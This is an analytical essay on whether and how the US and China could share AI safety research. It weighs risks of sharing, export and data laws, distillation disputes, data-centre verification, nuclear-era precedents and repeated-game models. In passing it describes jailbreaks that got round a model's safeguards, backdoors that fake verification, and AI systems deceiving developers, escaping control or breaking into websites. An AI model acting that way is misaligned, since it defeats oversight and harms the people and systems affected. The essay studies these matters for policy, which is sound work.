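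### Four ways that sharing can backfire

Bucknall and colleagues describe four risks that a state runs when it works on AI safety with a rival.

Joint safety research may make AI more powerful everywhere, which is a loss for a state that would rather keep the new abilities to itself. A state that thinks AI is already advancing too fast might not want anyone to do such research, even at home.

Joint safety research may also help the rival in particular, which worries a leading state most. For example, testers measuring the limits of a model's abilities look for ways to improve its performance. Researchers found that language models did much better on many tasks when told to "think step by step", and some developers now build that instruction into their products. A rival that learned a similar technique during a joint test could use it on its own models the same day.

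Some projects would expose secrets that have little to do with AI. To estimate how much damage hackers could do to a power grid with AI's help, researchers need to know the grid's layout and weak points, which few governments would show to a rival.

Finally, a partner may use the project to do harm. An engineer writing shared software could hide a backdoor in it, a secret way to get in or to switch off a check. A state could also use computers meant for safety research to train a dangerous system.

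#### A safety technique that made better products

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the best-known case of *capability spillover*, in which a safety result also makes AI systems more powerful or usable. People choose the better of two answers from a model. A second model learns to predict their choices, and developers train the first model to give answers that the second one scores highly. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an early version in 2017 as a way to teach AI systems goals that are hard to write down, which is a central problem of alignment.

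The technique also made language models much more useful. In tests that OpenAI published in 2022, people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of an ordinary model over a hundred times larger. OpenAI used the technique to train ChatGPT, released later that year, which helped start the commercial race in chatbots. The gain in safety was limited. Bucknall and colleagues point out that models trained this way are still vulnerable to *jailbreaks*, prompts that get round a model's safeguards.

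If a joint American-Chinese safety programme had perfected this technique in 2020, it would have made both countries' models better behaved and probably started the race earlier. But the basic method was already public, so Chinese companies could have developed it without the programme. How much a leader loses by sharing a result depends on how much sooner its rival gets it. The leader loses a lot if the rival would have needed two years to discover the technique, but very little if the rival would have found it in two months.

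#### Tests for biological weapons knowledge

To test whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, testers ask it about the steps at which an amateur would probably fail. Only an expert can write good questions of this kind, and the answers are a partial guide to getting past those steps. If an American government team shared its questions with Chinese colleagues, it would also reveal which steps its experts consider hardest. Even the scoring method is sensitive, because someone trying to build a dangerous model could use it to measure their progress.

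Rivals could cooperate while sharing less. Two teams could tell each other how they grade answers and keep test questions from leaking, without exchanging the questions. They could also test whether a model refuses to help, which requires fewer secrets than testing what it knows. Bucknall and colleagues mention early demonstrations of secure computing environments that keep test data private. In principle, one side could supply the model and the other the questions without either seeing the other's contribution, though both would still have to trust the equipment.

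Tests of whether a model gives false or biased answers carry much less risk, because nobody needs secret knowledge to write them.

### What is safest to share

The table shows how Bucknall and colleagues rate the four risks in each of four research areas.

| Research area | More powerful AI everywhere | Help for the rival | Exposed secrets | Openings for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
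| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluation | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

No risk is rated higher than moderate, but the ratings are preliminary judgements, and one of the two lead authors works at the Safe AI Forum, which organises the International Dialogues on AI Safety. The ratings also describe whole areas, so a careless project in a lower-risk area could do more harm than a careful one in a higher-risk area.

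**Protocols** are written procedures, such as a framework in which a developer states which abilities would make a model too dangerous to release. They are the safest area for cooperation because they mostly record what both sides already know. Both countries also have protocols to compare, since several Western companies have published safety frameworks and 17 Chinese companies have signed voluntary commitments drafted by a government-linked think tank.

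Politics can still undermine this work. Under World Trade Organization rules, countries are supposed to use international standards instead of their own. According to Bucknall and colleagues, Chinese authorities have used these rules as a pretext to impose on foreign companies standards that Chinese companies had pushed through an international body. They add that such misuse is the exception.

**Verification** has little effect on how powerful AI becomes, because it checks a claim about a system without improving the system. The two sides can also agree in advance how much an inspector may see. The Open Skies Treaty, for instance, lets members fly over each other's territory, but only with sensors of an agreed resolution.

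The main dangers come from the equipment. Engineers may need detailed knowledge of a rival's chips to build a monitoring device, and an inspector in a data centre may learn how its owner protects it. A partner could also hide a backdoor that lets it fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in public and paying people who find flaws. That would help with software, but people checking a public design cannot tell whether someone tampered with a particular device in the factory.

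**Evaluation** is riskier because some tests contain secrets and joint testers may need special access to an unreleased model. Research on what makes a test reliable avoids most of these risks.

**Infrastructure** has the worst ratings because a shared computing cluster has so many uses. But sharing one would give the partners a better chance of noticing if one of them used it to get ahead. Ordinary testing software carries little risk.

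The ratings don't measure how much rivals would gain from cooperating in each area. Protocols are safe to share largely because nobody learns much from them, and a pool of only protocols would leave out failed experiments and new alignment methods. There is a better case for starting with verification, because it carries little risk and a verification device that only one side trusts is nearly useless to both.

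### What the law allows

Even low-risk projects have to pass legal and security checks. Academics who work with colleagues in a rival country typically have to consider whether anyone could misuse the results and whether their partners have military links. Their institutions may also ask them to check sanctions lists and the US Commerce Department's list of export-controlled items. Companies face further rules, such as US reviews of foreign investments that might affect national security. Bucknall and colleagues criticise these procedures for depending little on which technology is involved, so a project on labelling AI-generated videos can raise much the same questions as one on hacking.

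American export rules generally exempt published research. This protects ordinary academic cooperation, but not the exchange of unpublished results.

Chinese law raises similar problems. The Data Security Law of 2021 restricts sending "important data" abroad. A 2023 revision of the Counter-Espionage Law widened that law's scope to cover documents and data related to national security, without listing which ones. A 2024 revision of the state secrets law also requires officials to protect "work secrets", which are not state secrets but could do harm if disclosed. A Chinese engineer who wants to send a foreign colleague the log of an AI failure at a power company may not know whether this is legal, so the safe choice is not to send it.

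Beijing also restricts the sale of Chinese AI businesses. In 2026 it blocked Meta from buying an AI agent tool with Chinese founders, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*.

#### The suspension of Anthropic's models

The law can suddenly cut off foreign researchers, as it did in the United States in June 2026. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It also gave a few partners Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Three days later the American government barred all foreign nationals from using either model. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign staff, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone.

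This was the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model, according to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. American law can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner as an export, even if that person is in the United States.

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who got round Fable's safeguards and used it to find software flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several weaker models could find the same flaws, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot. If so, the order denied foreigners something they could already get from a Chinese model, though Anthropic had an obvious interest in making this point. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time.

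The suspension had little direct effect on cooperation with China, where Anthropic did not offer its models. But foreign partners now have reason to doubt that access to an American model will last for the length of a joint project. The suspension could also discourage companies from reporting flaws, since one report led to the withdrawal of a very widely used product.

Anthropic responded by sharing more, but mainly with Americans. It promised the US government earlier access to its models and faster warnings about jailbreaks. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, it also began to draft a common scale for how serious a jailbreak is. The scale would consider:

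- how much the jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do;
- how many kinds of attack it helps with;
- how little work an attacker needs to use it;
- how easily someone could discover it.

Anthropic hopes this work could become a template for global coordination. Chinese companies could use such a scale without seeing inside anyone's model, but Anthropic named none of them as partners.

### Free-riders and company secrets

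Two states might fail to pool their research even if they trusted each other's intentions. As in the earlier example of a public good, each would spend too little on new work. They might also fail to share accident reports, because each may want to read the other's and hide its own.

Suppose that a state that reports an accident loses 2 points through embarrassment, and its rival gains 3 from the report. If both states report one accident, each gains 1 overall. If one state reads its rival's report but hides its own accident, it gains 3 and the rival loses 2. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and repetition may not solve it, because a state can punish a rival for withholding a report only if it finds out about the accident.

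An agreement could sensibly start with accidents that are hard to hide from the other side. According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology consultant Paul Triolo thinks a likely reason for a warning would be an AI agent that breaks into websites in the United States or China. The victim might notice such a break-in, whereas a model that deceives its developers inside a laboratory leaves no such trace abroad.

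Commercial secrecy helps explain why laboratories hide finished results. Free-riding does not, because finished results are easy to share. Companies know the most about how advanced models fail, but publishing a failure may help their competitors and alarm their customers. OpenAI, for example, hid the full reasoning of its o1 model from users, citing competitive advantage as one reason. Safety researchers would like to read that reasoning because it might show whether a model was planning to deceive someone.

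Commercial rivals can still work together, as the plan for a jailbreak scale shows. But Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic as well as competing with it, and all three companies answer to the same government. American and Chinese companies have much weaker ties to each other.

### The quarrel over copying

American companies also fear that foreign users will copy their models. One method is *distillation*, which means prompting one model for outputs that can be used to train another (Toner, 2026). In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models through 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. According to Just Security, the exchanges drew out Claude's reasoning and its ability to carry out tasks as an agent. OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek in a letter to members of Congress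 (Defense One, 2026).

The White House followed in April with a memo accusing China of copying American models on an "industrial scale". Asia Times reports that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called the accusation groundless. Most of the public evidence comes from American companies with a commercial interest in the dispute, although three of them have reported similar activity.

The quarrel affects safety research because testing a model looks a lot like copying it. In both cases, someone sends the model many prompts and keeps the answers. The accounts in Anthropic's complaint averaged only about 670 exchanges each, and a thorough safety test can easily need more. A company that tries to block copiers may therefore block foreign testers too.

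Copying also gives American companies a reason to share their safeguards. A Chinese developer that copies a model's abilities without its refusals could end up with a model more dangerous than the original, for Americans as well as Chinese. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), White House science adviser Michael Kratsios gave a related warning that copying can remove the guardrails that keep a model's answers "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking".

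So far, the dispute over copying AI models has led to more sharing within the United States than between the United States and China. In a memo, the White House promised to give American AI companies intelligence about foreign copying, according to The Next Web's *White House accuses China of industrial-scale AI model distillation*.

### What counts as safety?

Two governments can both want safe AI and mean different things by it. After a two-week standoff between the US government and Anthropic, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had worked with the company to ensure its model's "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Since 2023, Chinese rules have required public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values". Neither government would want to help the other with that sort of safety. But a method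 that makes models refuse requests more reliably could help a censor as well as a biosecurity expert, so some American researchers might hesitate to share it.

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and Chinese officials count American AI among the dangers. In September 2026, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote that advanced American models could threaten China's critical infrastructure, according to NDTV's *Explained*.

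The two industries also disagree about openness. Many Chinese developers let anyone download their models, partly so that security teams can inspect and adapt them. Hugging Face used a Chinese model, GLM-5.2, to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's agents after finding more restricted American models less useful. But people can also remove the safeguards from a downloaded model. American companies with closed models treat protecting them from theft as a basic precaution, which makes little sense for a model that its developer gives away.

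The two sides are closer on loss of control. According to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, Brian Tse, who runs the consultancy Concordia AI, says that Chinese and American experts largely agree about the risks but frame and rank them differently. A 2024 Chinese government framework said that future AI might copy itself, seek power and compete with humans for control. In November 2026, an article in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that AI could threaten human survival. In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) cautions that the warning may reflect only the journal's view and that the article does not call for a slowdown.

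Even so, the two sides would have to agree on some definitions before they could work together. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted by The Straits Times, asked whether an AI "incident" would mean a stolen model, an AI-assisted intrusion or a market crash. A stolen model might be a disaster for its American owner but of no concern to a Chinese safety official.

### Does sharing mostly help the side that is behind?

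"When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," President Trump said in September 2026, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He put the American lead at a year or more.

His argument has some force. Suppose American laboratories know ten useful methods and Chinese laboratories know six, four of which the Americans also know. If they pool everything, both know twelve, so the Americans have learned two and the Chinese six. The leader usually has more to teach, and if the methods also make AI more powerful, sharing them shrinks its lead.

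But if the methods only make AI safer, the United States also benefits when China learns them. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) cites a test in which the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 refused requests for help with biological weapons less reliably than American models did. Americans would benefit if Moonshot, the model's developer, fixed this, because a pandemic started with the model's help could reach the United States.

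Brundage and Werner (2025), in *America First Meets Safety First*, add that export controls can delay powerful Chinese AI but not prevent it. If they are right, withholding safety research will not keep China from having powerful AI, but it may make that AI less safe. They admit that safety and capability are "deeply intertwined", so they do not propose sharing everything with "safety" in its name. They argue that the two were just as intertwined in nuclear technology, and that the superpowers still found things to agree on. The comparison is helpful but imperfect, because a state can describe a lock for a warhead without explaining how the warhead works, while nobody knows how to separate safety from capability in some alignment methods.

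Some Chinese commentators suspect the opposite, that talk of safety helps the side that is ahead. When the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI spoke in favour of a slower pace in September 2026, the state newspaper China Daily called it a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance, as CNA reports. Global Times complained that shutting China out would raise the risk of losing control of AI. Both papers were criticising a slowdown led by American companies, and Global Times's complaint is close to an argument for joint safety work.

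#### Legitimacy without compliance

Sceptics also worry that China could use cooperation to win goodwill abroad, signing statements and helping to write the rules while its companies carry on as before. This fear has a precedent. In 2015 China and the United States promised not to steal trade secrets by hacking, and three years later American officials accused China of breaking the promise.

This objection is strong against broad declarations, which a government can sign while giving up almost nothing, but weaker against joint research, where each side can see what the other has contributed. If a Chinese team brings a useful test, American researchers can run it and keep it, whatever Beijing does next. The objection also applies to both countries, since the suspension in June gave Chinese officials reason to doubt that an American promise of access would last.

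In September 2026 the Chinese scholar Liu Chong argued that the two countries could adopt common terms for AI risks without sharing model parameters, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has the parameters can run the model, so a company would be very reluctant to give them to a rival. Common terms would therefore not "open up" American AI in the way that Trump fears. They fall under protocols, which have the lowest risks in the ratings above.

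Common terms would reveal a little once officials used them. A government that reports a "serious loss of control" admits that one of its systems escaped its control, and perhaps that the system was powerful enough to do so. But this reveals much less than sharing the model would, so Liu's proposal is a good answer to the fear of giving away technology. The doubt about compliance is harder to answer, because a government can agree on a definition and then never report anything that fits it.

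### Which refusals make sense?

A state may refuse to exchange safety research because the law forbids it or because it cannbe sure that its rival would keep its side of the bargain. If the state would still refuse with both obstacles removed, it has a good reason to. Otherwise, at least one of these obstacles is blocking an exchange that both sides may want.

Suppose a state has a safety result that would spare it harm worth 3 if its rival used it. The result would also make the rival's AI more capable, and the state counts half of that gain as its own loss. Sharing the result would also involve legal work, delay and the risk of prosecution, which add a loss of 2.

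| Rival's gain in capability | Value of sharing without legal costs | Value with legal costs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| 8 | −1.0 | −3.0 |

The state should share the first result despite the legal costs and keep the third even without them. The law makes a difference only to the second, which the state would otherwise want to share. (The numbers are invented.)

Some exchanges would be unwise even if relations between the rivals improved. Test questions about biological weapons and details of a power grid's weak points could do great harm in the wrong hands. States would also be unwise to share an alignment method that would give the rival a large jump in capability, or to work together on a project in which engineers could not detect a backdoor. Better technology might change this. For example, if two states trusted a secure computing environment, they could test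 each other's models for dangerous biological knowledge without revealing their questions.

The other obstacles mostly block exchanges that both sides would want. Vague data laws and export rules can stop harmless projects as well as dangerous ones. Free-riding is rational for each state, but both would rather exchange accident reports than not, so they need a way to catch cheating. Different ideas of safety rule out joint work on political content, but not on models that escape their developers' control.

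A company may lose money by revealing why its model failed, even when its country would be safer if a rival knew. In that case, the government could pay for the disclosure or require it. But if the explanation would also show a rival how to build a much better model, both the company and the government have reason to keep it secret.

The fear of distillation is likewise a good reason not to give a rival's researchers unlimited access to a model's reasoning, but a poor reason to refuse to compare test methods. Trump's objection to opening up is also much stronger for advanced models than for a definition of an AI accident, which the United States could share while giving up almost nothing.

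## What has led rivals to share safety work before, and what could do so now?

Rivals have usually shared safety work because an accident on one side could hurt the other and the work revealed little about how to build anything dangerous. The United States described its nuclear locks to the Soviet Union for these reasons, and after Chernobyl, reactor operators from East and West began to review each other's plants. The United States and China could take similar steps on AI now, because these steps need little trust and no enforcement. Using shared knowledge or threats to make a rival hold back is much harder.

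### A gift that protects the giver

A Permissive Action Link is a lock that stops anyone without its code, such as a rogue officer or a thief, from arming a nuclear weapon. The Kennedy administration gave the Soviet Union the basic designs because an unauthorised Soviet launch could have killed Americans. Bucknall and colleagues add that the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing secrets about the weapons.

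A gift of this kind makes the rival less likely to lose control of its AI. In the earlier model, winning is worth 1, losing is worth −1 and loss of control is worth −9. If both states are racing with a 20% risk of losing control, and one gives the other a method that cuts the other's risk to 5%, the giver's average payoff rises by 0.6, even if it doesn't trust its rival and gets nothing in return.

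But the giver gains nothing if it thinks losing the race is as bad as loss of control, because it then expects to lose 9 whenever its rival wins, whether or not the rival's system works. The gift also raises the rival's payoff from racing alone from −1.0 to 0.50, so a rival that would have paused if the giver did would now rather race. Sharing a safety method is therefore a better idea when both sides are already racing than when fear is holding the rival back.

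In the 1990s the Clinton administration reportedly refused to help China with locks for its nuclear weapons, for fear of revealing too much about American warheads. Modern locks sit deep inside a weapon, so they are harder to explain without also explaining the weapon. Many alignment methods are similarly hard to share because they are part of how a developer trains a model.

RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) suggests that America avoid giving China technical help and instead discuss topics such as procedures for managing risk or reporting incidents. This may be too cautious for tools that are already public. Any Chinese developer can download Inspect, the British government's software for testing models, and Britain is probably safer if some do.

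### Measuring together

The Joint Verification Experiment grew out of a dispute over a treaty. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. American officials said they could not measure Soviet tests well enough to catch a violation, and by 1987 neither country had ratified the treaty. That year, weapons scientists from both countries met in Geneva to help the diplomats. In the experiment the next year, each country set off a nuclear explosion at its own test site while scientists from both measured it there.

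The two countries finally ratified the treaty in 1990. According to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*, the scientists' work made this possible and began the cooperation between the two countries' weapons laboratories.

Van der Vink and Paine (1993) give a less flattering account in *The Politics of Verification*. They point out that both countries said they were already keeping to the limit, and argue that American officials exaggerated how hard it was to check.

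Seismic stations can estimate the size of an explosion from the waves it sends through the Earth. The American formula relied heavily on tests in Nevada, where hot rock deep underground weakens the waves, so an equally large explosion in Kazakhstan looked bigger. American scientists had seen this problem in 1965, when the formula put an 80-kiloton test in Alaska at 300 kilotons. In 1977 an Air Force panel agreed that a correction was needed, but chose one about half as large as the data suggested. American officials then accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations for most of the 1980s, although repeated reviews found no technical basis for the charge.

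President Reagan wanted another method, in which the shock wave crushes a cable buried about ten metres from the bomb. Engineers have to install the cable before the test, so this method can never detect a secret test. Van der Vink and Paine quote a former Pentagon official who said some of his colleagues considered this a virtue, because arguments over the cable delayed a complete test ban. During the Nevada experiment, the cable method gave a yield of 155 to 163 kilotons for the American explosion, which was over the limit. The Soviet press reported that distant seismic stations had measured 140 kilotons.

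Van der Vink worked for a seismology consortium and Paine for an environmental group that wanted a test ban, so neither was a neutral observer. But a 1988 study for Congress also found that well-calibrated seismic stations would be about as accurate as the cable. The experiment probably helped the treaty, mainly by answering the objection politicians had raised in public. It could not make those politicians want a stricter treaty. A government that does not want an AI agreement could likewise keep asking for better instruments.

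Joint measurement makes a state more confident that its rival is holding back and helps it detect cheating sooner. This reassurance may be all the two sides need in a stag hunt, but in a prisoner's dilemma they also need a penalty for cheating.

#### Checking data centres

For AI, joint measurement would mean checking how states use their chips. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that rules for AI in data centres could become verifiable within a few years if governments made a serious effort. One scheme would put simple monitoring devices in data centres. Both sides could then analyse the results in a dedicated data centre that both had inspected, without seeing each other's private data. Detailed rules for AI in weapons would be much harder to check, because armies would not want inspectors near the weapons.

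Researchers are already working on parts of such a system:

- *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses the electric current that an Nvidia H200 chip draws to check what the chip is doing. The recordings include training hidden inside the ordinary running of a model.
- *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device on the link between a data centre and the outside world. It would record the traffic so that inspectors could check it later.
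- *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) suggests slowing the connections between chips. Large-scale training needs chips to exchange far more data than running a finished model does.

Combining several methods improves accuracy. In seismology, if each method is accurate to within a factor of two and their errors are independent, two methods together are accurate to within a factor of 1.6, and three to within 1.5. (For *Z* methods that are each accurate to within a factor of *K*, the combined factor is *K* to the power 1/√*Z*.) The improvement could be smaller for AI, because a cheat would try to fool all the instruments at once.

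A bigger weakness of the comparison with nuclear tests is that seismometers around the world can detect a 150-kiloton explosion, but not a training run in an undeclared building. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that checks on chip use would give high confidence only if they covered virtually all the relevant clusters. Users could also disguise forbidden work.

AI also has no equivalent of the 150-kiloton limit. The superpowers agreed on that limit and then spent 14 years arguing about how to measure compliance. AI engineers are building measuring tools before anyone has written a rule, which may not be a bad order. If American and Chinese engineers knew what they could measure, their governments could choose a limit that inspectors could check. Verification had little to do with the choice of 150 kilotons, since Kissinger raised the American proposal from 100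 overnight because the defence secretary insisted.

An AI version of the 1988 experiment would be fairly cheap. Each country could use published methods to train a small model in one of its own data centres, while engineers from both countries measured power use and network traffic. The host could then hide a second training run to test whether the visitors detected it. Neither side would have to show the other an advanced model, though the visitors might learn something about how the host protects its buildings.

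Some people in both countries want this kind of work. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that Washington use its AI dialogue with Beijing to prepare verification measures. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University, Dong asks Chinese and American scientists to find ways of checking AI systems without exposing trade secrets. Amodo, which supplies measuring hardware and would benefit from more inspections, cites the Joint Verification Experiment as an inspiration in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*. In *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, Cankaya describes AI verification as a field in its infancy, short of both talent and money.

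### Institutions on neutral ground

In 1972 the Cold War superpowers set up the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) near Vienna. Scientists from both blocs worked there on shared problems such as energy and the environment. The National Interest's *Can the U.S. and China Cooperate on AI?* proposes a similar institute for AI safety, with American and Chinese funding and researchers from around the world. In a weaker version, each country would fund alignment research at home and the scientists would meet once a year.

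An institute like this reduces duplication and makes each new project easier to start. If both governments pay in advance, it can also make up for some of the underspending on safety research. The governments need little trust in each other if all the institute's research is public. According to The National Interest, officials worried about spies at IIASA, but espionage never became a major problem because the institute did no secret research.

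The Reagan administration stopped paying for American membership in IIASA in the early 1980s, partly because it feared technology leaks, and private donors helped keep the Americans in. The institute still exists.

An AI institute that did only public research would be similarly safe, but rivals would miss much of what they could learn from each other. Most alignment research is public anyway, according to The National Interest. That fairly describes academic work, but not what companies learn from their own accidents and unreleased models.

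Unofficial contacts already do part of an institute's work. A prize essay, China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), finds that joint research on AI governance grew even as cooperation on policy broke down. A dialogue between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University produced a shared glossary of AI terms, which could save officials some time when they have to define an AI incident.

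#### What happened to nuclear cooperation with China

The United States and China have shared nuclear safety work before, with good results and several interruptions. In January 1979 Harold Agnew, then director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, dined with a Chinese physicist at a banquet in Washington, not knowing that the man had led experiments for the Chinese bomb. Hecker (2026) recounts in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* that the meeting led to an invitation to China. Agnew later became the first Westerner to visit the Chinese nuclear test site, and he took home rocks for American scientists who wanted to know how the ground there carried seismic waves. Similar information about Kazakhstan would have prevented some false accusations against the Soviet Union.

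Hecker credits cooperation with the United States for China's modern system of nuclear regulation and for better protection of its nuclear materials. Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos, took part in such exchanges himself, so he may be inclined to think well of them. He also acknowledges that China is moving towards an arsenal that rivals those of the United States and Russia, so making its nuclear materials safer has not kept China from expanding its arsenal.

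A programme between American and Chinese weapons laboratories ended in the late 1990s amid accusations that China had stolen warhead designs. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) describes how Stanford University and Chinese agencies later worked together on nuclear dangers, including terrorism, from 2014 to 2020. In 2016 the two governments opened a nuclear security centre outside Beijing. NTI (2026), an American non-profit, says that strategic competition has since derailed official work on nuclear security, though experts from both countries still met at the centre in July 2026.

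The improved rules and practices outlasted the official contacts. Joint training for AI testers might also remain useful after relations worsen, although methods for testing AI go out of date much faster than methods for guarding plutonium.

#### A joint laboratory

*The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) proposes a much more ambitious plan. The two countries would merge a leading American laboratory with a leading Chinese one, such as OpenAI with DeepSeek, and make the result the best in the world. Goldstein and Salib reject an AI version of disarmament because it would mean giving up enormous wealth and cures for diseases. The two countries could instead promise to share every new model, since copying one costs almost nothing, but either could secretly keep a better model for itself. Neither would gain much by doing so if the joint laboratory were always ahead.

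The laboratory would build one base model and adapt it into an American and a Chinese version. Each country would also get about half of the computing power for running AI models, because a model is of little use to a country that cannot run many copies of it.

The plan lowers a state's chance of winning if it races alone. In the earlier model, at a 5% risk of losing control, racing alone against a paused rival is worth 0.50. If a secret project had only a one in ten chance of overtaking the joint laboratory, it would be worth 0.05, and its cost might well be more than that. (This leaves out the danger from the joint laboratory itself.)

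Each government would have to be sure that the other had put its best people and chips into the laboratory, which would take much the same inspections as a pause. The United States would also give up its advantage in computing power, and someone would have to enforce the equal split. IIASA needed none of this, because neither superpower would have lost much if the other had done better research elsewhere.

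The International Space Station shows that the United States and Russia could share a very expensive project to which each brought something useful. But since 2011 Congress has barred NASA from most direct cooperation with China, and China has built its own station.

The joint laboratory's effect on safety is also uncertain. Goldstein and Salib expect it to be more careful because it would have no close rival to worry about. That is plausible, but it would aim to build the most powerful AI in the world, and no equally advanced laboratory would be checking its work.

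### What accidents have changed

On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine. The Soviet government said nothing to the outside world until 28 April, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation. By the end of September, countries had adopted two conventions. One requires a state to tell others quickly about a nuclear accident if harmful radiation may cross a border, and the other covers emergency help.

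In 1989 the companies and agencies that run nuclear plants founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators at a meeting in Moscow. Its members visit and review each other's plants, and exchange reports of accidents and near misses. They keep the reviews confidential so that staff will speak more openly. Sharing this information was an important change for the Soviet Union, where secrecy about a 1975 accident near Leningrad, at a reactor similar to Chernobyl's, had kept other operators from learning from it.

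The accident changed what governments believed about the danger, made sharing information more valuable to them, and made silence more embarrassing. But it did not make the conventions enforceable. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium that scientists traced to the southern Urals. Russia denied any accident and suffered no penalty under the notification convention.

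The planned AI incident channel is an early version of notification. Two Brookings experts told VOA what it might cover. Kyle Chan expected it to cover serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks with AI.

An attacker can claim that an attack was an accident. To illustrate with invented percentages, suppose China finds an American AI agent in its power grid and thinks an accident and an attack are equally likely. America would call to explain after 90% of accidents, but would also call after 30% of attacks and claim they were accidents. A call would then raise the probability of an accident to 75%. Now suppose America could back up its call with genuine technical records after 90% of accidents, but with fake ones after only 5% of attacks. A call with records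 would raise the probability to about 95%. The two sides would also have to protect the records, which could show how the agent works.

The channel could also fail in the kind of crisis the governments built it for. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Regular exchanges about minor incidents would help officials find out whether the other side answers.

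AI has no operators' association that includes both countries. Four American companies founded the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's main safety body, in 2023. Nuclear operators had two reasons to cooperate that AI companies mostly lack. They seldom compete for customers across borders, and an accident at one plant can turn voters against all of them. If one AI company has an accident, its competitors might gain customers. A disaster that frightened people away from the whole industry could give AI companies a shared reason to cooperate, but a loss of control might leave nobody able to learn from it.

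### Why future dealings can sustain cooperation

Nobody can force a state to report its accidents, but a rival that catches it hiding one can stop cooperating in future.

In the original prisoner's dilemma, a state gets 3 for cheating alone, 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both cheat. Suppose the states play repeatedly, and each cooperates until the other cheats, then never cooperates again. A state that keeps cooperating gets 2 in every round, while one that cheats gets 3 once and 1 in every later round.

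Let *δ* be how much the next round matters to a state compared with the present one. It is higher when states are patient and when they are likely to meet again. Keeping the agreement is worth 2/(1 − *δ*) in total, and cheating is worth 3 + *δ*/(1 − *δ*). A state therefore gains nothing by cheating if *δ* is at least one half. In general, this holds when *δ* is at least (T − R)/(T − P).

The prospect of a decisive lead weakens this threat, because a state with such a lead does not need its rival's cooperation. Suppose a state that cheats has a probability *h* of gaining the lead in the first round, after which it gets 3 in every later round. Cooperation now requires *δ* to be at least 1/[2(1 − *h*)].

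| Chance that cheating brings a decisive lead | How much the next round must matter |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 25% | 67% |
| 40% | 83% |
| 50% or more | No level is enough |

Slow detection also makes cheating more attractive, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model of hidden capabilities. If there is no decisive lead but cheating goes unnoticed for four rounds instead of one, *δ* must be at least 84%.

Repeated play therefore suits joint safety work better than a pause near the end of an AI race. A state that hides an accident report gains little and may lose access to its rival's reports for years, whereas a state that secretly trains a superintelligence might never face punishment. Repetition does not help at all in a deadlock, because a return to mutual defection does not punish states that prefer it.

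Refusing to cooperate ever again is also too harsh a punishment when states can make mistakes. With a 5% chance of a false alarm in each round, cooperation under that rule would last only about 20 rounds on average. In computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980, the winning program used a milder rule called tit for tat. It cooperated first and then copied its opponent's previous move, so it punished cheating but resumed cooperating once its opponent did. The superpowers were even more forgiving over nuclear tests. The Soviet Union denied years of false accusations, and both countries continued to say they were keeping to the limit.

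### Knowledge in exchange for restraint

In Stafford and Trager's "IAEA solution", a leader shares discoveries with a laggard that gives up one dangerous technology. The prospect of further sharing gives the laggard a reason to keep its side of the deal, and if the leader stops sharing, the laggard can start racing again.

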